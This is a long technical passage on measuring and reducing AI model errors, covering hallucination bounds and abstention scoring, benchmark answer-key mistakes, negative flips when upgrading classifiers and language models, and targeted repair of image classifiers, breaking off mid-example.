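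We divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements V and errors E, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. A classifier must then identify the valid items in a test where half the items are drawn from the training distribution and half are chosen uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as this classifier if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

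Write err for the probability that the model generates a false statement, and m for the share of test items that it misclassifies. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

Suppose the only statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person. A model that has learned nothing about this person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the 364 false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. No date has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

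In the proof, a false statement above the threshold has a weight of at most 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. To statements below the threshold, a well-calibrated model assigns about the same total probability as the training text does. The valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest of the total must go to errors.

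The result depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the training loss changes when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ were not zero, some such rescaling would reduce the loss, so pretraining should tend to reduce δ. This is a good reason to expect a small δ in a base model, but post-training has different objectives and can make δ large.

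The bound is also useful only where errors far outnumber valid statements. A true-or-false question has one of each, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is uninformative. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer. The error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach. Kalai and colleagues apply it to trigram models, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence avoids this error.

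### Facts that appear once

Such improvements don't help with a birthday that the training text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common these gaps are from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two local councillors' once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 2/10. This rate also estimates the chance that the next mention would be of somebody missing from the text, by a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate. The model may well have memorised the councillors' birthdays, but their number indicates how many similar people the text leaves out, and the model can only guess those people's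 birthdays or abstain.

For N training examples, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. With a singleton rate of 20%, a million examples and no miscalibration, the guaranteed error rate for birthdays is only about 8%, because the third term is large. With a billion examples it is about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

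The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random, independently of the other answers. It also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. Birthdays fit these assumptions well, but nationalities do not, because a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on when hallucination is unavoidable, points out that an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala also depends on an assumption. When the training text is large enough, that bound is uninformative unless the facts are assumed to be "regular" in a technical sense.

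*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the research, reports that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. It also discusses invented references, which the singleton rate does not explain. Models have often invented them, even though academic publications tend to appear many times in training text, on web pages, CVs and reference lists. This does not contradict a lower bound on the error rate, since a model can always make more errors than the bound requires. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

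### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers argue that hallucination is inevitable, among them *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). Kalai and colleagues disagree. They describe a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, which is consistent with their lower bound on the error rate because the program is badly calibrated. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, checks the bound for a model that always says "I don't know". If the training text gives a certain birthday 80% of the time and says "I don't know" otherwise, then 2m and δ are both 0.8 for this model, so they cancel and the bound permits an error rate of zero.

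Suzuki, He and colleagues reply differently, arguing that hallucinations "are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible". This distinction matters for an acceptance criterion because a proof that every model must be wrong on some input rules out a zero-defect standard but is compatible with an error rate of one in a billion.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem uses only the probabilities of a model's final outputs, and they say explicitly that it covers models that reason or search. Galileo's *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate?*, a software vendor's blog post, is therefore wrong to object that their framework assumes models map inputs directly to outputs. The post notes that current models often reason step by step and then count letters correctly. Such reasoning reduces letter-counting errors because it makes valid answers easier to recognise, which lowers m, but it does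 not reduce errors about an unrecorded birthday. A better objection is that most people use models after post-training, when δ may be large and the bound may guarantee very little.

Abstention also has limits. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, points out that any system can avoid false answers by always abstaining, so what matters is how much it can answer. Imamura considers formal theories of mathematics that are consistent and rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. No program that always produces an output can say "yes" to every provable statement of such a theory and "no" to every refutable one, even if any output is allowed for the rest. So a program that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes abstain on a question whose answer has a proof. This is a worst-case result, and Imamura notes that it does not estimate how often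 deployed models hallucinate.

### When to abstain

Abstaining also withholds some answers that would have been correct. In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for balancing errors against abstentions, under which a system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above a fixed threshold and otherwise abstains. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of abstention, because this one withholds the answers most likely to be wrong.

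Suppose a model has to answer 1,000 questions and its confidence is accurate:

| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |

If the model answers every question, it makes 205 mistakes. A threshold of 50% reduces the mistakes to 65 but also removes 60 right answers. A threshold of 90% leaves five mistakes, but the model abstains on half the questions. To make no mistakes, it would have to give up the remaining 495 right answers as well.

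The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and stating this rule in the question. With confidence p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, but its own formula and the 2026 version give 3.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.2 points and should answer.

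Ordinary accuracy scoring does not penalize wrong answers, so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give it some credit, though possibly less than it gives an answer rated fair that contains false statements.

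### Similar accuracy, different error rates

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model is still far from reliable, since more than half of the answers it does give are wrong.

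When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.6%. They then told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the first run was therefore due to abstaining more often rather than to having less knowledge than o4-mini.

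The same paper tests a simple patch that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. On SimpleQA, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also lost accuracy, so a developer trying to climb an accuracy ranking would reject the patch for all four models. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the patch improved scores at every penalty for wrong answers that was tested, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

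The experiment shows that accuracy rankings can discourage a useful fix, but not how much of today's hallucination those rankings cause. The four models also handled stated penalties badly. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, each scored below zero without the patch, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

Better scoring may not settle what developers should aim for. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident false answers to an admission that the model did not know.

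Post-training can reduce hallucination along with other unwanted behaviour, and researchers can edit a single false fact in the weights, but neither method gives a model all the facts it lacks. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

### Current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra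 led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 44.

In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. The published scores imply roughly these results, which do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding:

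| | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about nine points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon per 100 questions. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. If each loses 9, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about −130 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 18. These calculations assume that telling the models the penalty would not change their answers.

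Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that a model got fully right. It is the share of wrong answers among the rest. For Claude Fable 5.1 it is about 69%, although only 22% of the model's responses are wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the older version of the test, the lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI had suggested that recognising its limits may be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

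These figures don't measure how often models make false statements in ordinary conversation, because the questions are deliberately hard. They do show why an acceptance criterion for a model that can abstain needs both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered. The same was true of the IDx-DR trial, in which the device gave no judgment on the photographs of 33 patients.

### Mistakes in the answer key

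All these measurements depend on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong on 3% of a benchmark's questions, a perfect model would have a measured error rate of 3%. A model that is wrong on 1% of questions would have a measured error rate of about 4%, and three quarters of its recorded mistakes would be errors in the key. A measured error rate below 3% would be suspicious, because the model must have reproduced some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps after memorising them in training.

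Programming benchmarks, which use automated tests as their answer key, have a similar weakness. SWE-bench gives a model real problems from software projects and counts its repair as correct if the tests pass. A working repair will fail if a test requires the exact wording of an error message that the problem description never mentions. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a subset of these problems, and the research organisation Epoch AI issued a corrected set of FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, also has a revised version with fixes to its instructions and test environments. According to Artificial Analysis, the aim was for scores to reflect what the models can do, not gaps in the environments.

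Many benchmarks also use a language model to mark the answers. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders make mistakes even in mathematics and sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Their own SimpleQA results depend on grading by GPT-4.1.

Reviewers can find mistakes in an answer key by checking the questions that strong models fail. This reveals right answers that the key rejects but misses wrong answers that it accepts, so the corrections tend to raise scores. Checking a random sample of passes as well would avoid this bias but take more expert time. A developer who wants to demonstrate a lower error rate needs a more accurate key. A key with one mistake per 1,000 questions would on its own produce about three failures in the 3,000 tests needed to show an error rate below one in 1,000.

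## Upgrading an image classifier: fewer errors overall, new errors on old inputs

Even when every test label is correct, an error rate does not show which inputs a model gets wrong. A new version of an image classifier can make fewer mistakes than the old one and still misclassify many pictures that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of upgrading software that manages a photo collection. The owner has seen the old version label those photos correctly, so every new mistake feels like a step backwards. A change in the classifier's outputs can also break other programs that depend on them. According to Yan's team at Amazon, this is why companies seldom update trained models, even though researchers keep publishing improvements.

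### Positive and negative flips

A negative flip, again, is an input that only the old model gets right, and a positive flip is one that only the new model gets right. Suppose both versions classify the same 10,000 images:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

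On a test set of 10,000 images, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the new model misclassifies 400 images that the old one got right. These errors are called negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of all test inputs, here 4%. (Some papers divide by only the inputs that the old model got right, which gives 4.4%.) Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, added the negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. Here it is 400 out of 800, so the upgrade introduced half of the new model's errors.

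Flips account for the whole change in the error rate:

new error rate = old error rate − positive flip rate + negative flip rate

The error rate after this upgrade is 10% − 6% + 4% = 8%. An upgrade with 200 positive flips and no negative ones would also give an error rate of 8%, so a developer who compares only accuracy can't tell the two upgrades apart.

### Flips between real networks

Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They started with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and replaced it with either a second ResNet-18 or one of two larger networks. The last column is the negative flip rate divided by the new error rate.

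| Upgrade from ResNet-18 to | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flip rate | Negative flip impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a second ResNet-18 | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 19% |
| DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 18% |

The upgrade to ResNet-50 corrected about 928 mistakes per 10,000 images and introduced about 489. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 caused negative flips on about 3% of images, meaning that AlexNet classified them correctly and ResNet-152 did not.

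In the first row, the researchers trained the same network twice on the same pictures. The second network is no better than the first, yet about one in five of its errors is new. The same thing happened with two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of images, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences are negative flips, as Yan's team assumes, the negative flip rate is 5.2%.

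These rates would be higher if the networks' mistakes were independent. The first ResNet-18 is right on about 70% of images and the second is wrong on about 30%, so independent mistakes would produce negative flips on about 21% of images. The actual rate is less than a third of that, because networks with the same training data share many of their mistakes.

Variation between training runs complicates the testing of patches. Suppose a developer adds pictures of child pedestrians to the training data, retrains the network from scratch and finds negative flips on 6% of the test set. Retraining without the new pictures might have caused just as many. To isolate the patch's effect, the developer also has to retrain without the new pictures and compare the results. Starting both runs from the same pretrained weights does not eliminate the variation. When Yan and colleagues did this on iNaturalist,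 a collection of photographs of species, the negative flip rate was 7.77%.

### Why average loss allows flips

During training, the usual loss for one picture is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct category. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all pictures. Suppose there are two pictures and two categories, so the network is right whenever p is above 0.5:

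| | p for picture A | p for picture B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Retrained model | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Improved model | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The retrained model has the same average loss as the old one but gets picture A wrong instead of picture B. The improved model has a lower average loss than either and also gets picture A wrong. The average has no term for the old model's answers, so training can produce a model that gets picture A wrong if this lowers the loss on other pictures by more than it adds. Many settings of a large network's weights give similarly low average loss, and the random starting weights help determine which one training reaches.

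### Training the new network to follow the old one

Positive-congruent training is Yan and colleagues' name for any method that tries to reduce both the error rate and the negative flip rate. Their own method, focal distillation, adds a term to the loss that penalises departures from the old network:

1. Run the old network on every training picture and record its raw score for each category, before it converts the scores to probabilities.
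2. Set c to 1 if the old network classified the picture correctly, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Train the new network on the ordinary loss plus, for each picture, the penalty (α + βc) × ½‖new scores − old scores‖².

The constant α sets how closely the new network should follow the old one everywhere, and β adds extra weight where the old one was right. With α = 1 and β = 5, the same departure costs six times as much on a picture that the old network got right. The researchers tried several settings on the pair of ResNet-18s:

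| α | β | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

The best setting removed nearly two thirds of the negative flips and added only 18 errors per 10,000 images. Applying the penalty only where the old network was right (α = 0) worked poorly. Yan's team explains that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images before it can reproduce the part that was correct. When β was too large, both the error rate and the flip rate were higher than with no penalty.

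The penalty also prevents some improvements when the new network is supposed to be better. In the upgrade to ResNet-50, focal distillation avoided about 197 negative flips per 10,000 images but lost about 265 positive flips, so the new network made 68 more errors than it would have without the penalty. The error rate rose much more in a test that combined a larger network with more training data, from 23.81% to 27.90%, while the negative flip rate fell from 3.56% to 2.44%.

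A simpler method gives extra weight in the ordinary loss to the pictures that the old network got right. For the upgrade to ResNet-50, this lowered the error rate to 24.41% and the negative flip rate to 3.78%. On iNaturalist, however, it raised the error rate from 41.06% to 45.47% and the negative flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07%, so a developer can't rely on it without testing.

### Averaging many networks

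An ensemble is a group of networks whose scores are averaged to give one answer. Each training run produces its own accidental mistakes, and averaging cancels many of them, so two ensembles differ less than two single networks do. When Yan and colleagues replaced one ensemble of 16 ResNet-18s with another, the negative flip rate was 1.70% and the error rate was about 26%, both lower than with focal distillation. As they added networks, the error rate soon levelled off but the negative flip rate kept falling.

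An ensemble of 16 networks has to run all 16 on every picture. In this experiment it had 187 million weights, compared with 12 million for a single network, and Yan's team considers it impractical for large systems. The full benefit also requires the old model to be an ensemble, so a company that has already released a single network cannot get it.

### Adding categories and examples

Neither method reduced negative flips much when the new network had to learn more categories. Yan and colleagues trained an old network on 500 ImageNet categories and a new one on all 1,000, then tested both on pictures from the original 500. The negative flip rate was 8.05%. Focal distillation reduced it only to about 7%, and small ensembles to 6.72%. One reason is that the new network has 500 additional categories, all of them wrong for these pictures.

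*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses this case by preserving margins, the gaps between a network's score for the right category and its scores for the others. With a wide margin, a small shift in the scores does not change the answer. The method reduces negative flips in the old categories, but it can leave the network worse at the new ones.

Extra examples of existing categories don't always help either. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, repeatedly added labelled pictures to a training set and retrained the network. Accuracy rose steadily on both main test collections. The negative flip rate between rounds fell on CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, but rose on CIFAR-100, which has 100. They suggest that a network with few examples per category has less stable boundaries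 between categories, so new examples move them further.

### Deliberately altered pictures

A flip count on ordinary pictures can also miss a loss of security. An attacker can sometimes make a network misclassify a picture by changing it slightly, and some networks are trained to resist this. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven such networks on 2,000 pictures. They counted a robustness negative flip when their attack on a picture failed against the old network but succeeded against the new one. Even when the new network was more robust on average, this happened on roughly 2% to 6% of pictures.

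Angioni and colleagues then used focal distillation to fine-tune the new network, and in one case the negative flip rate on unaltered pictures fell from 3.27% to 1.12%. But the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded rose from 40.65% to 84.05%, probably in large part because the fine-tuning used only unaltered pictures. They developed a version that trains on altered pictures and also imitates the new, more robust network. Over ten upgrades, it reduced the negative flip rate on unaltered pictures by one percentage point on average and left robustness almost unchanged. A developer who had tested only unaltered pictures would have preferred focal distillation, which reduced that rate more.

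### Upgrading language models

Cai and colleagues found similar flip rates in language software. In one task, the software turned requests to a voice assistant into structured commands. Moving to a larger pretrained model raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but 3.3% of requests were negative flips, which made up a quarter of the new model's errors. In a grammar task, about a fifth of the word-level errors were new even when only the random seed changed.

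A language model can produce several plausible answers to one request. In the proposed remedy, the new model generates ten candidates, and the old model picks the one to which it assigns the highest probability. For the voice-assistant upgrade, this cut the negative flip rate from 3.16% to 0.69% and raised accuracy slightly, from 87.04% to 87.49%, but the company has to keep both models running.

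Developers who fine-tune a general language model for a task have to repeat the fine-tuning when a new general model comes out. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adds a further round of training to make the new fine-tuned version more compatible with the old one. The model in training learns to match the new version's probabilities for tokens it predicts correctly and the old version's for tokens it predicts wrongly. This reduced negative flips by 40% in the best case, an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

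Another approach is to send risky inputs back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs that an update had made an answer wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of programming problems, the old models solved 43 to 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions.

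No warning sign worked best on every kind of task. The new model's confidence was the most useful on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. Sheng and Lu tested fairly small models and turned off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning, so the best warning signs for larger reasoning models may differ.

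Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, tried to restore a lost ability by copying weights from one model to another without further training. On 50 mathematics questions with answers limited to 128 tokens, Phi-3.5 got 16% right and the older Phi-3 got 30%. Copying 64 of Phi-3's layers into the newer model raised its score to 26%, or five more questions. This is weak evidence of a repair. The newer model scored higher than the older one when the limit was 512 tokens, so its apparent loss may have come partly from running out of tokens. All the experiments used mathematics questions, so they didn't test whether the copied layers damaged other abilities.

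### Checking old successes before release

A developer can also use a regression gate, which reruns examples that the old model passed and blocks the new model's release if more than a set number now fail. This resembles regression testing of conventional software, except that it may allow a few failures.

Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, describe an automated system from the company Fastino Labs that uses such a gate. It groups a deployed model's failures by type and builds training data from corrected failures, similar inputs with different answers, and some of the old training data. It then retrains the model and accepts the result only if the model does well enough on the failures and fails no more than two examples it previously passed. Otherwise, the system tries again or goes back to the best earlier version.

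In the company's own tests, performance improved or stayed level in all seven scenarios, while naive retraining reduced it by up to 43 percentage points. The gate explains only part of this difference, because the test data included deliberately bad examples that the naive method used without filtering.

Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed count because a percentage would allow more regressions on a larger test set. But a fixed count also makes the gate stricter on a larger set. If two of 300 old successes fail, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.1% on the true failure rate, compared with about 0.2% if two of 3,000 fail. If the system tries many versions and releases the first to pass, that version may have passed partly by luck, so the developer needs fresh examples to confirm the result.

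Such a gate would be hard for a network retrained from scratch to pass. In the image experiments, the second ResNet-18 failed on about 9% of the pictures that the first one got right, so it would fail about 28 of 300 old successes. With focal distillation, it would still fail about 10.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a similar limit to a narrower change. It leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a component that can replace an answer with an abstention. The method uses separate test images to set the threshold for abstaining so that few previously correct answers are lost. Because the component can't produce a new answer, the only possible regression is an unnecessary abstention.

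### When to choose the less accurate model

Suppose an ordinary mistake costs 1 and a negative flip costs 1 + k, where k is the extra harm from breaking something that used to work. The average cost per input is then

error rate + k × negative flip rate

For the upgrade to ResNet-50, focal distillation has an error rate 0.68 percentage points higher than ordinary training and a negative flip rate 1.97 points lower, so it is the better choice of the two if k is above about 0.35. The simpler method of reweighting pictures had a lower error rate than either, and focal distillation beats it only if k is above about 2.5.

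The extra harm is large when people or programs have adapted to the old model. For example, a clinic that knows its classifier fails on blurred photographs may have a nurse check all of them. If a new version handles blur better but fails on some sharp photographs, nobody is checking for those mistakes, and the clinic may be safer with the old version until it changes its procedure. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that consistency can be valuable even when both versions are wrong, because users may have learned to work around the old mistakes.

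If nobody has relied on the old model's answers, k is close to zero and the more accurate model is usually better. For example, a patient having a first eye screening gains nothing if the new model's mistake is one the old model would also have made. Consistency is also a poor goal when the old model has a serious fault, because training a new model to imitate the old one can preserve the fault.

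The cost formula treats all negative flips alike, which may be wrong. The negative flip rate, like an error rate, only counts mistakes. In the first example, it is 4% whether the 400 flips are scattered among unrelated pictures or all come from one new fault.

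## Correcting chosen mistakes in image classifiers

Some mistakes are so harmful that a developer has to stop them, even if they barely affect the error rate. One way is to block the harmful output with ordinary code, which is reliable but also blocks that output when it is correct. Another is to change the network so that it classifies the misclassified pictures correctly, but this usually corrects only some of the mistakes and can introduce new ones elsewhere.

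### Gorillas in Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015, which labelled pictures so that users could search for people, places and things. In June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, tweeted that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015), Google said it was "appalled", and Yonatan Zunger, an executive there, ranked the mistake high among the bugs he never wanted to see.

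Google stopped applying the label and promised longer-term fixes. Simonite's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (Wired, 2018) found that one of those fixes was to remove gorillas and some other primates from the app's vocabulary. Wired had tested the app on 40,000 pictures of animals, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database (2018). PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* reported in May 2023 that searches for gorillas still failed. The Museum of Failure's undated exhibit text, *Google PHOTOS*, claims that the block was still in place nearly a decade after the incident, but this is weaker evidence than the press reports.

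The block doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't make the network worse at recognising dogs or bridges, and a programmer can confirm by reading the code that the app never displays the word. But somebody who photographs gorillas at a zoo can't find the pictures by searching for that word. The network may also still confuse the two kinds of picture, and any other program that uses its scores would have the same fault. A block in one product also doesn't protect another company's users. Michigan Public (2021) reported a similar mistake at Facebook, which showed the prompt "Keep seeing videos about Primates?" under a misidentified video.

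### What a threshold can and cannot do

A less drastic patch would be to show the label only when the network is very confident, by requiring the picture's score for that category to exceed a threshold. Blocking the label is the extreme case, where no score can reach the threshold.

Suppose a network's gorilla scores for photos of people follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its gorilla scores for photos of gorillas follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A better network separates the two groups more widely by centring the scores for gorilla photos on 6.

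| Threshold | False labels per million photos of people | Gorillas missed, centre at 4 | Gorillas missed, centre at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 32 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 84% | 16% |

With the weaker network, raising the threshold from 3 to 5 almost eliminates the false labels but increases the share of missed gorillas from 16% to 84%. Reducing one kind of mistake always increases the other, unless the network gets better at telling the groups apart. The better network misses only 16% of gorillas at a threshold of 5, with the same number of false labels.

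Blocking the label can still be the sensible choice. In a collection with a million photos of people and 1,000 of gorillas, the weaker network with a threshold of 5 would find 159 of the gorilla photos and falsely label an average of 0.3 photos of people. If one such false label does more harm than missing about 550 gorilla photos, blocking the label is better than using this threshold.

Real scores also don't follow neat bell curves, because networks are sometimes confidently wrong. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows a photo of a fox squirrel that a network classified as a sea lion with 99% confidence. A threshold high enough to stop mistakes like this would also remove many correct labels.

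Lifting the block would also require a lot of evidence. By the rule of three, Google would need to test about three million independent photos of Black people and find no false labels to show that the false-label rate is below one in a million.

### Training on the failures and searching for neurons

The obvious way to improve the network itself is to train it further on the pictures it gets wrong. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that retraining from scratch on the old and new pictures together can take days or weeks, and that the original training data may no longer be available. Fine-tuning on a small set of failures is quicker, but if the set contains few examples of what the network already does well, the training does little to protect those abilities.

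*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to make more use of a small number of failures. DeepRepair learns the visual style of the failing pictures and generates training pictures in that style. HUDD groups the failures by heatmaps of the network's internal activity, finds typical cases in each group, and retrains the network on similar pictures.

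Other methods change only the weights that seem responsible for the failures. Arachne, for example, works in two steps:

1. It uses gradients to find weights that affect the failing pictures more than the pictures the network gets right.
2. It searches for better values for those weights by differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate settings and keeps the ones that work best.

NeuRecover instead looks for an earlier stage of training at which the network classified the picture correctly and compares the weights from that stage with the current ones, much as a programmer looks for the change that introduced a bug.

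### Repair with a guarantee

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method guarantees the right output on every input in a list, as long as some change to one chosen layer of the network can achieve this. Such a change is hard to find in an ordinary network. In the type they use as an example, each internal unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A weight therefore affects both whether a unit is on and how much it contributes when it is on. Changing the weight can switch units on or off, so its effect on the output can suddenly change direction. Finding a repair for even one layer is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

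Their solution is to separate the two roles:

1. Make two copies of the network, called the activation channel and the value channel.
2. Run the input through the activation channel, whose weights never change, to determine which units are on.
3. Calculate the output with the value channel, using the on and off settings from the activation channel.
4. Make the repair by changing one layer of weights in the value channel.

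Before the repair, the two copies have the same weights, so together they behave exactly like the original network. Once the on and off settings are fixed, the output for a given input changes linearly with the chosen layer's weights, so each requirement on an output becomes a linear inequality. Finding the smallest change that satisfies these inequalities is a linear programme, a standard problem that existing software can solve efficiently.

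Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example of a network with a single input number, x. For x between 0 and 2, the network's output is b − a, where unit a outputs x and unit b outputs x − 1 if this is positive and 0 otherwise. The network therefore outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair must change the output at x = 0.5 to between −1 and −0.8, and the output at x = 1.5 to between −0.2 and 0.

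Write Δa and Δb for the changes in the weights that connect x to the two units. With the on and off settings fixed,

output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5Δa

output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5Δa + 1.5Δb

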